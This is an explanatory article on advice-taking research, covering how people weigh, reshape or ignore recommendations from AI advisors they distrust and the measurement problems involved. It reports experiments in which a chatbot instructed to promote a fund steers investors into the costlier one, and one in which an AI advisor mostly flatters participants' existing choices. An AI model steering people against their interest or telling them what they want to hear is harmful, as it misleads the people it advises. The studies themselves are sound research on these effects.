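# How decision makers selectively adopt, reshape and launder recommendations from distrusted AI advisors

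## How advice-taking is studied and measured

Advice-taking is what people do with a recommendation when the final choice remains theirs. Psychologists have studied it with a standard experiment since the mid-1990s, first with human advisors, then with statistical formulas, machine-learning models and, recently, chatbots. Some newer studies examine distrusted advisors, those the decision maker considers, fairly or not, less reliable, less legitimate or less welcome than the alternative. People often say they distrust an AI system and then use its output anyway, sometimes without noticing.

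A hypothetical example shows why advice-taking is hard to measure. A city official is deciding what to do about a restaurant that has failed two hygiene inspections. An AI system proposes closing it for 180 days. The official thinks this is absurd, tells a colleague so, and orders a 40-day closure. Other officials in the city, who handled similar cases without the AI system, ordered closures of about 20 days. When asked, the official says, sincerely, that the AI system played no part in the decision.

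That may be true. The official may be strict, the restaurant may have been dirtier than most, or the city may send its worst files to the office that has the AI system. To tell whether the proposal caused the extra 20 days, a researcher would have to give the same file to many comparable officials, randomly choose which of them see the proposal, and compare the closures that the two groups order. The group that doesn't see the proposal would show what officials do when nobody has suggested 180 days. A clear difference between the groups would show that the proposal lengthened closures on average, but not whether it lengthened this one.

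### The judge-advisor system

Most researchers who study advice ask each person for an opinion before and after the advice, so that people serve as their own comparison. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced this set-up, called the judge-advisor system. A participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, usually a numerical one, such as the number of calories in a meal or the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and answers again, free to keep the first answer, copy the advisor's or give a different one. Some experimenters pay for accuracy, which gives judges a reason to take good advice.

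The usual measure, which goes back to Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, is a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first says 100, hears 200 from the advisor, and settles on 130. The judge has moved 30 of the 100 units that separated the two opinions, so the weight is 30/100 = 0.30. If the advisor had said 40 and the judge had settled on 82, the weight would be −18/−60, again 0.30. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who averages the two opinions scores 0.5, and one who copies the advice scores 1. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative score. Average weights of around 0.3 are common with human advisors.

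The ratio measures how far somebody moved, but not why. Harvey and Fischer trained people to a low, medium or high level on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Judges took more advice from advisors who were more experienced than themselves, which looks like an attempt to be accurate. But even experienced judges took some advice from novices, and Harvey and Fischer concluded that people are reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share the responsibility for a costly error. Reluctance to reject help and a wish to share responsibility could both lead somebody to take advice from an advisor they think little of. An experiment with human advisors cannot show whether people feel the same reluctance to reject help from software.

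Most of what is known about how people use advice comes from laboratory participants who did not have to answer to anyone for their decisions. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020. About 82% used laboratory experiments and 22% used field data, with a few using both. In the typical experiment, an anonymous participant with no official position revises an estimate within minutes, will never meet the advisor, and risks at most a small payment. In organisations, the decision can take months, the advisor is often a colleague, and a mistake can waste time or damage the decision maker's status or reputation. The field studies also concentrated on whom managers ask for advice, and much less on what they do with it.

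### Where the formula breaks down

When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Agreement is common, though, and it can affect confidence. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which the closer the advice was to the first estimate, the more it raised judges' confidence in their final answer. Judges often left their estimate unchanged, in which case the formula would record a weight of 0 even if they had become more confident.

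The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is 100, the advice 102 and the final estimate 105, the weight is 2.5. A few such cases can distort an average, so researchers usually trim them. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, cite measurement problems like this as a reason to drop the ratio and propose estimating the weights by regression instead.

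The measure can mislead most when advice is drastic. Schultze and colleagues found that judges gave less weight to advice that was very near or very far from their own view, yet the absolute size of their adjustment kept growing with distance. If the official in the invented case had written down 20 days before seeing the 180-day proposal and then settled on 40, the weight of advice would be (40 − 20)/(180 − 20), or 0.125. That looks like near-total dismissal, even though the closure has doubled. These experiments come from research on human advice, so applying the pattern to AI systems is an inference, but with any advisor a low weight on an extreme proposal can still mean a large change in the decision.

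The formula also cannot separate deliberate use of advice from unintended pull. A judge could give a final estimate of 130 because they thought the advisor had a point, or because they rejected the advice but seeing it had raised their idea of a reasonable number. *Assimilation to External Cues*, by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, groups advice-taking with anchoring, the shift of a judgement towards a value one has merely seen, because in both cases estimates move towards an outside number. In anchoring, that number can be random. The judge may also have reconsidered and would have raised the estimate without any advice. Researchers can rule this out with a group that answers twice and receives no advice. To separate deliberate use from unintended pull, they need a further test, for example a comparison with people who see the same number and know that it carries no information.

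Asking judges for a first estimate can change how they use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu, in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, used statistical imputation to reconstruct the initial opinions of judges who had not been asked for them. In a calorie-estimation task, these judges were more willing to consider advice and gave it more weight. In a probability-forecasting task, omitting the first estimate produced a hidden bias towards judges' existing beliefs and reduced their accuracy. The direction of the effect thus seems to depend on the task, and a weight measured in the laboratory may not apply to an official who never recorded a first estimate.

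One way to avoid this problem is to measure advice-taking without first estimates. Suppose a study randomly shows each official a proposal of either 180 or 30 days, and the two groups then order 42 and 24 days on average. The proposals differ by 150 days and the average decisions by 18, so the pass-through, the share of the difference in proposals that carries over to decisions, is 12%. This is a causal estimate because the assignment was random, but it doesn't show whether the officials meant to use the advice.

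Averages also hide differences between people that matter when advice is distrusted. A mean weight of 0.30 could mean that everybody moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three in ten people copied it and the other seven didn't move. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies with a model that first estimates whether a judge declines, adopts or compromises, and then how far a compromiser moves. Compromise was the most common strategy overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised.

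Finally, the formula works only for answers on a numerical scale. There is no measurable distance between "suspend the licence" and "send a warning letter", and no point 30% of the way from approval to rejection. For such choices, researchers count switches. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision, talked with a conversational AI, and decided again; across all the versions of the AI, 38–44% switched from approval to rejection. A switch rate is easy to interpret, but it misses people who keep the same answer with less conviction and includes people who would have switched on reflection alone. It also doesn't help when people finally choose an option that neither they nor the advisor named at the start. In that case, experimenters have to compare how often people choose each available option with and without seeing the advisor's proposal.

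### Trust, preference and use

Research on AI advisors uses two terms for opposite preferences, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. The term predates present-day AI systems, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) defined it to cover any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) note that some writers also use it where nobody knows which forecaster is better, and some even where the humans are better, in which case the aversion is not a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the reverse preference, which they named algorithm appreciation, across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks.

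Automation bias is following an automated system's output despite warning signs or contrary evidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, connect it with complacency and a belief that the system is superior. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can apply these labels only if they know whether the advice was right, so they cannot distinguish good judgement from obedience just by counting how often people agree with an AI system.

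An official may say in a survey that people rather than algorithms should make a certain kind of decision, yet sign whatever the system fills in when making one. These responses are consistent because the survey and the signature measure different things. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with rating scales. Preference is a choice between advisors, such as a person and an algorithm. Use is how the advice affects the decision.

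Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found something similar among students, who complained of AI systems' hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but relied on them heavily. They trusted human experts more, but social barriers kept them from asking those experts. Because the evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, it is better at suggesting why trust and reliance diverge than at showing how often they do.

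In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) also found that people's preferences for a source of advice did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Participants forecasting geopolitical events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, and in the second study they liked a mixture of the two best. Persuasiveness depended mainly on how far the advice was from the participant's own forecast and how confident the advisor was compared with the participant. These participants did not choose their advisors. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants did. They tended to pick the hybrid when it was available, and then revised their forecasts no differently from participants who had picked another source.

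The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether feedback about past results turns people towards algorithmic forecasts or away from them. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that one group of studies had recorded which forecast people preferred, while the other had measured how much advice they took. When they measured preference in the second group's type of task, the conflict disappeared. Sunstein and Gaffe also cite emerging evidence that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgements than when they answer hypothetical questions.

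In *Personalized to Persuade*, trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance after the analysis controlled for participants' first stance, but the coefficient was modest (0.21, against 0.48 for the first stance) and no other dimension of trust had a significant effect. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale whose scores predict people's intention to rely on a system. That intention is also self-reported, however, and the review recommends measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately. Reported distrust of AI advice is therefore weak evidence that people do not use it.

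### What the behaviours alter

A decision maker who does not want to follow an AI system can change several things besides the size of the adjustment. The table sorts these behaviours by what they change, using the licensing office as the example.

| What changes | Behaviour | In the licensing office |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the advice | Discounting; selective adoption | The official gives the system little weight, or follows it only when it proposes what the official already had in mind |
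| Content of the advice | Reshaping | The official keeps the idea of a closure, cuts its length and writes new reasons for it |
| Attributed source | Laundering | The file presents the system's proposal as the official's own assessment |
| Set of options | Option-space contamination | With 180 days on the table, 40 looks moderate, and a fine no longer comes to mind |

The weight of advice measures only what is in the top row. A judge who copies the advisor scores 1 whether or not they admit it, and the measure doesn't record that a judge never considered a fine. The rows also overlap in practice. An official who chose the 40-day closure may have given a small weight to a large number, trimmed the proposal, or found 40 days mild next to an extreme option. To tell these apart, an experimenter can vary the number of days proposed, offer or withhold the 180-day option, and compare what officials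 write about the source of the decision with a log of what the system showed them.

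## Discounting: does distrust reduce an AI advisor's influence?

People who distrust AI can still be influenced by it. To conclude that they are safe from its influence, we would have to assume that they prefer other advisors, that they make little use of advisors they don't prefer, and that advice they make little use of has little effect on them. Any of these assumptions can be false. Somebody may prefer a human advisor and still give an AI system's number as much weight as a human's, or may reject the system's answer and come away less sure of their own.

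### What a poor reputation costs an advisor

As a baseline, a meta-analysis of 53 articles, mostly on human advisors, found that judges moved 39% of the way towards advice on average (346 effect sizes, 17,296 participants). They moved 48% of the way when experimenters described the advisor as high in quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 32% when it was low. The analysts considered the difference between neutral and low too small to treat as real.

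Suppose an official is inclined to close a restaurant for 20 days and the advisor proposes 60. At a weight of 48% on the advice, the official would order about 39 days, and at 32% about 33. The poor description therefore reduces the advisor's influence from about 19 days to about 13.

Some of those thirteen days may be justified. If two people make independent errors, with no bias in either direction, the most accurate way to combine their estimates is to give the advisor this weight:

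best weight = (judge's error variance) / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

Two equally accurate estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. If the advisor's typical error is one and a half times the judge's, its error variance is 2.25 times as large, and the best weight for its advice is 1/3.25, or about 0.31. Moving 32% of the way toward the advice is therefore about right when the advisor is somewhat less accurate than the judge, and far too much when its answers are worthless. "Discounting" can mean giving advice less weight than one's own opinion or less weight than its accuracy justifies. A judge who gives the advisor in this example a weight of 0.31 is discounting only in the first sense.

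The pooled figures probably overstate how far people follow advisors they think poorly of. When a judge moves away from the advice, researchers usually record the advice as ignored, which hides any backlash. Studies with small effects may also have gone unpublished. A statistical correction for this lowers the three figures to 41%, 36% and 29%. The kind of question seems to matter at least as much as the advisor's reputation. When judges knew nothing in particular about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones.

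Applying any of this to AI requires a further inference. A participant who hears that an advisor is a novice learns something about the advisor's accuracy, but a person who dislikes AI may think it accurate and object to it for other reasons.

### Distrust and the choice of advisor

Early research on algorithms seemed to conflict, with Dietvorst and colleagues documenting aversion and Logg and colleagues documenting appreciation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that aversion follows errors users have seen and appreciation appears under some conditions, so the same person could show either.

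When asked which advisor they would rather have, people often choose a human. Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study in which participants strongly preferred human experts to AI, apparently more so for health than for money. They were also more willing to follow a human expert on health than on finance, while their willingness to follow the AI was the same for both. The preference for humans therefore seems to have been stronger on health because the human expert looked better, not because the AI looked worse. Because a preference compares two advisors, it does not reliably predict what someone will do with advice from one of them.

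Distrust can still protect people by keeping them from asking AI for advice. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns. The underlying report, Devlin and Stilgoe's *AI: the growing UK pushback*, also shows that people's use of AI doesn't always match their attitude to it. Members of Generation Z are more likely than others to use AI regularly, to see more risks than benefits in it, and to limit their use. Most people in the survey thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Not asking can't protect someone whose employer's software displays a recommendation in every case file, so what matters is how they treat that advice.

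### Investors who got the advisor they did not want

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested whether distrust reduces an AI advisor's influence in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026) describes the procedure in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants said whether they would rather take financial advice from a human or an AI system, and most chose the human. They then studied investments, with real money to win or lose, and made a provisional decision. Each received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor and could then change the amount invested.

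Random assignment is important because people who choose an AI advisor tend to like AI, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of the advisor with the effect of their attitude. In this study, many participants who wanted a human advisor got an AI system.

In all three experiments, participants gave about as much weight to the AI's advice as to the human's. In the one experiment that also looked at trust, participants who trusted AI less chose a human advisor more readily, so the first step of the protective argument held. But low trust did not make them less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike the technology for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular piece of advice. An investor who resents AI companies for their use of personal data could still agree with an AI's advice to put less money into a risky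 fund.

The result agrees with what Himmelstein and Budescu found in geopolitical forecasting, where liking a source did not make it more persuasive. A poster by Musso and Kappes, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, makes the result's limits clearer. It reports two investment experiments, apparently the first two of the three. The first had 138 participants and 32 rounds of decisions, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. The average weight of advice in the first was 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advisors. Participants had rated their preference at an average of 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI advisor) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 meant indifference.

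That is a mild preference, so "hate" in Antipov's headline overstates the typical participant's view. The poster also reports that, in both experiments, people with strong preferences did take more advice from the advisor they preferred. If most participants are nearly indifferent, a sample can show no average difference between advisors even if a minority discounts AI advice heavily. The poster concludes that preferences "barely matter" and that participants' stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary reservations about AI do little to limit its influence, but weaker evidence about people who object to it strongly.

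A study of investing seems to show the discounting that Musso and Kappes did not find. Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi asked 3,600 people in the United States to respond to stock-market predictions from human analysts, AI systems or the two together. According to RNZ's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, people were generally less likely to follow advice if they knew that AI was involved. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) adds that women, Democrats and people with more knowledge of AI responded more to the AI's forecasts.

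One plausible explanation is that Verdickt and Stradi's participants only imagined receiving advice, while those in Musso and Kappes's study had money at stake and a specific decision to revise. Sunstein and Gaffe's contrast between actual and hypothetical judgements supports this explanation. A person answering a hypothetical question may be reporting an attitude to AI in general. But the studies also differ in their participants, their dates and the advice itself, so it remains a guess until somebody runs the same task with and without real stakes.

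### When the advisor has a conflict of interest

Musso and Kappes studied distrust their participants already had. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tried to give participants a reason for distrust. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units of the experiment's currency from every payment and 9% of the final value, and fund B took 6 units and 3%.

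Whatever the index did, the final value of a plan with regular payments of *x* was proportional to:

fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91

fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97

Fund A is better with payments of 50 (43.7 against 42.7), and fund B is better with payments of 100 (91.2 against 89.2). They are equal with payments of about 66.7. Participants chose *x* before they saw the exact fees, so for each of them one fund was better in every possible market. A recommendation in this experiment is therefore certainly right or certainly wrong, unlike in most studies of financial advice.

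Some participants chose alone. Others talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. The chatbot was simply an AI advisor for half of these participants and their bank's AI advisor for the other half, who knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Another group talked to human advisors who earned a commission if the investor picked a particular fund. Most of these advisors were ordinary participants, but a small exploratory group said they worked as financial advisors.

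| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Human, ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Human, professional advisor | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The last column shows the share of choices that changed when the researchers changed which fund the bank's chatbot promoted, which was about 55%. Greubel and colleagues had expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical and so weaken the chatbot's influence, whichever fund it promoted, but they found no significant weakening for either fund.

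For a chatbot promoting the worse fund, the difference between the bank's version and the neutral one was 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.0. The data are therefore compatible with the disclosure reducing the chatbot's influence by up to about 9 points or increasing it by up to 7. Even a 9-point reduction would have left most of the neutral chatbot's 29-point harm.

The warning was also rather weak. Investors learned that the bank had an interest, but not how large it was or which fund it favoured, so a suspicious investor would have had to guess that the chatbot was recommending whichever fund paid the bonus. "Your bank earns £2.50 if you choose this fund" might work better, though Greubel and colleagues cite research by Salvi and others (2026) in which explicit disclosure of sponsorship did not significantly reduce chatbots' ability to promote sponsored products. We also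 can't tell from investors' choices whether the disclosure failed to create distrust or created distrust that had no effect.

Being good at the task did not protect people either. Investors who put in at least 67 units per period, for whom fund B was better, chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice. That fell to about 48% when a chatbot promoted the wrong fund, and to 70.5% when a human advisor did. Some of these investors may have simply picked the fund with the lower management fee, which was the correct choice in this group, and it is presumably easy to talk people out of such a shallow rule. The other investors chose correctly only 28.1% of the time without advice, but 74.4% of the time after the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund and 85.6% after the bank's chatbot did. Refusing to listen to any chatbot would therefore have prevented the harm in the first group, but at the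 expense of the second group's improvement.

The chatbot may have beaten human advisors whose interest was also disclosed because its arguments were more persuasive. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisors were human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Controlling for this score reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 to 2.2 percentage points, although 6.3 points remained when the analysis also controlled for language style. This fits Musso and Kappes's idea that people judge the recommendation more than its source. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so its ratings may be biased towards its own way of arguing.

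People choosing between two funds also cannot follow advice in part. Portfolio decisions, like those in the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), can better show when people follow only some of the advice.

### Trusted advice that changed nothing

If distrust doesn't reliably affect an advisor's influence, trust might not either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or decided without advice.

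Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisors and its advice as more convincing, both by a large margin (about 0.9 standard deviations). Yet those who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a human and £30.40 for those without advice. None of these differences in giving was statistically significant, and a Bayesian analysis found weak to moderate evidence that there was no difference.

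The transcripts suggest why. When advisors named a sum, the AI and human averages were nearly the same, at £36.70 and £35.90. The AI also tended to go along with participants. The researchers coded 87% of the AI advisors as affirming what the participant was doing, compared with 47% of the human advisors. When asked directly how it would divide the money, the same model gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials, but it did not press that view in conversation. Advice that agrees with what people already think may please them and win their trust, but it can do little to change their decisions.

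This explains why AI and human advice did not differ in their effect better than it explains why neither had an effect. Both kinds of advisor suggested, on average, more than the unadvised group gave, yet donations did not rise. Perhaps people have firmer views about their own generosity than about fund fees. Some participants may also have raised their donations while others lowered them, leaving the averages equal, and a handful did change their donation by more than £50 during the conversation.

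The study is a useful warning against the exaggerated claim that AI advice influences everyone, whatever they think of it, but it doesn't show that distrust protects people from that influence. The Bayreuth chatbot had instructions to promote one fund, and it advised on a question that most people found hard. The donation chatbot had no option to promote, and its question was about the participants' own values. Those differences seem more likely to explain the contrasting results than any difference in trust, although no experiment has varied them together.

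### Effects on people who do not follow the advice

The last step of the protective argument is that advice people use little has little effect. This assumption is almost built into the weight of advice measure, which records only movement towards the advisor's answer. Two recent studies measured other things.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions in five experiments and always let them decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to this advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to decline, whether they had asked for it or it appeared automatically. Participants with access were right about a third as often as those without it, and were nearly twice as confident.

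When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought the AI's advice less and followed it less. They became more accurate and declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI, so using the AI less did not fully remove its effect. However, incentives caused this fall in use, and nobody has shown that distrust would work in the same way. A distrustful person might be more willing to say "I don't know", because they would be less likely to take the AI's fluent answer as a sign that the question was answerable.

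Rejecting AI advice can also leave decision makers less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on a 440-person experiment in which a computer's recommendation contradicted participants' own judgements. Participants were less confident when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, and the decline was larger among those who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. A loan officer who rejected such advice might approve the loan as planned but then ask for more collateral, or refer the next similar case to a superior.

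Comparing participants who rejected the advice with those who accepted it requires some care, because participants chose which to do. Accepting advice also removes the disagreement, which alone could make people more confident. And lower confidence is sometimes an improvement, since a person who rejects good advice ought to be less certain than before.

### How rejection can preserve distrust

Over many decisions, rejecting advice can prevent people from finding out whether their distrust is justified. This happens when they see the result only if they act on the advice. An official who dismisses a warning about a restaurant sends no inspector, and so may never learn whether the kitchen was dirty.

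Suppose an AI system flags restaurants for inspection and 70% of its flags are correct. An official starts with no opinion of the system and keeps a tally of correct and false flags. The official sends an inspector as long as the correct flags at least equal the false ones. Once false flags outnumber correct ones, the official dismisses every later flag, and the tally never changes again because no inspector checks whether those flags are correct.

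Call the chance that the false flags ever get ahead *h*. There is a 0.3 chance that it happens with the very first flag. Otherwise the correct flags lead by one, and the tally has to fall by one twice, which has probability *h*². This gives:

*h* = 0.3 + 0.7*h*²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7, and the smaller one is the probability. About 43% of officials would therefore end up permanently ignoring a system that is right 70% of the time. Each would be relying on real evidence from a short run of inspections in which the system did badly.

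Too much trust corrects itself. If only 30% of the flags were right, an official who kept sending inspectors would eventually see that false flags outnumbered correct ones, and would stop. An official who stopped sending inspectors out of distrust would no longer see the evidence that could change their mind. If people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, an error could have a lasting effect simply because it came early.

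The model is deliberately extreme. Real officials hear from colleagues, reconsider, and sometimes inspect a restaurant for other reasons. In many fields, people can learn the result whatever they decide. For example, an investor who ignores a share tip can still look up the price a year later. The problem is worst where checking is expensive and a missed case stays hidden, as with a tax return that nobody audits or a tumour that nobody biopsies. An office can avoid it by checking a random sample of the flags its staff dismissed. Checking even one in ten would keep the tally up to date, and officials who had given up on a good system would eventually have reason to change their minds.

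## Selective adoption: following AI advice that agrees with one's own view

Selective adoption means following advice when it fits one's prior view, stereotype or interest, and dismissing it otherwise. An official who distrusts an AI system might accept the recommendations that match what they already thought and find fault with the rest. This differs from uniform discounting and automation bias, where the official treats welcome and unwelcome recommendations alike.

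An office that records only how many recommendations its staff accept can't tell these patterns apart. Suppose two offices each employ two officials, and half of the recommendations that each official receives fit the view the official has already formed. They accept these shares:

| Office and official | Recommendation fits the official's view | Recommendation contradicts it | All recommendations |
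|---|---|---|---|
| North, first official | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| North, second official | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| South, first official | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| South, second official | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Both offices accept half of the system's recommendations. In the North office, one official follows almost all of them, which suggests automation bias if some of the files contained clear contrary evidence, and the other follows almost none. In the South office, both officials are selective. A researcher has to split the figures by official, as well as by whether the advice fits the official's own view, to see this difference. Splitting them by fit alone would give the North office 50% in both columns, which would wrongly suggest that each of its officials uses the system in a moderate, even-handed way.

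Selective adoption wastes most of the advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's independent judgement only where the two disagree. On yes-or-no questions, the South officials can therefore benefit only from the one in ten unwelcome recommendations that they accept. The welcome ones may still make them more confident in views they have never changed, just as agreement raised participants' confidence in Schultze and colleagues' experiments.

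### A teacher's name and a low score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both automation bias and selective adoption in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

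The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. Following the advice meant dismissing the teacher with the 4. In the second and third experiments, that teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that others in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively.

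| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Followed the score against a teacher with a Dutch name | Followed the score against a teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The last two columns cover only participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants).

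Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants almost equally, and civil servants followed the algorithm less, whereas automation bias would have made people follow the algorithm more. About nine in ten participants went against the score, whichever source it came from. The experiments are good evidence that people don't defer to a number just because a computer produced it, at least when they make a single decision with the contrary evidence beside the number.

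These findings are much weaker evidence about an official who has forty files to finish and would have to look for contrary evidence, or one who has watched the system get things right for a year. Researchers have documented automation bias mainly in aviation and healthcare, where people routinely use reliable systems. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that public officials might also defer more as they gain experience with systems that work well.

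The second experiment weakly supports the selective adoption hypothesis. About 47 of 383 participants followed the score against El Amrani, and about 35 of 409 followed it against a teacher with a Dutch name, an odds ratio of 1.50. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned because they predicted its direction, but not in the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). It shrank and lost significance when they excluded participants who hadn't read the task properly.

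With the Moroccan name, the share of people following the score rose from 6.2% to 12.9% when it came from consultants, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% when it came from the algorithm. The difference between these increases was not significant (p = 0.147), so it could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that an algorithm's apparent objectivity would make people feel free to act on prejudice, and the data don't support that. But the data also contain little direct evidence that people adopt algorithmic advice selectively, because most of the effect came from the group with human advisors.

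The results could also reflect ordinary discrimination rather than selective use of advice. El Amrani always had the lowest score, so the design can't distinguish participants who would have voted against a teacher with that name anyway from those who found the low score more believable because of the name. Giving El Amrani the highest score in some versions, or showing no scores, would separate the two explanations.

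The pattern was significantly reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to follow the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (odds ratio 0.57, p = 0.020). They answered in February 2021, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag families for fraud checks. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but acknowledge that some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey panel with links to the government.

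This result doesn't show that professional training protects officials from selective adoption. The civil servants also differed from the citizens in age and education. And they all saw the version in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best written evaluation, which made the score harder to defend. To learn what training does, researchers would have to give both groups the same version at a time when no such scandal was in the news.

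### Judges who override risk scores

American judges have used risk scores in real cases for decades. The scores usually come from simple point systems, and the studies below didn't measure whether judges distrusted them, so applying the findings to distrusted AI advisors is an inference. The studies do show what happens when experienced officials are free to ignore an algorithm.

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version the state adopted in 2011. Defendants got points for factors such as a new charge while another case was pending (7 points) and earlier misdemeanour convictions (2 points). Totals of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high, and judges learned the category but not the total. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money bail. About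 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but in the months before the law, judges had waived money bail in only 32% of them.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compares cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law, and estimates that the recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line. Most judges already had the risk categories, so the recommendation gave them little new information. Albright attributes the effect to judges taking less of the blame when they follow a recommendation and the defendant reoffends. If so, judges may accept advice partly because it suits their interests.

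Judges still departed from the recommendation in many cases. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. (This measure differs from Albright's because some defendants get out by paying.) The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016 as judges returned to their earlier habits.

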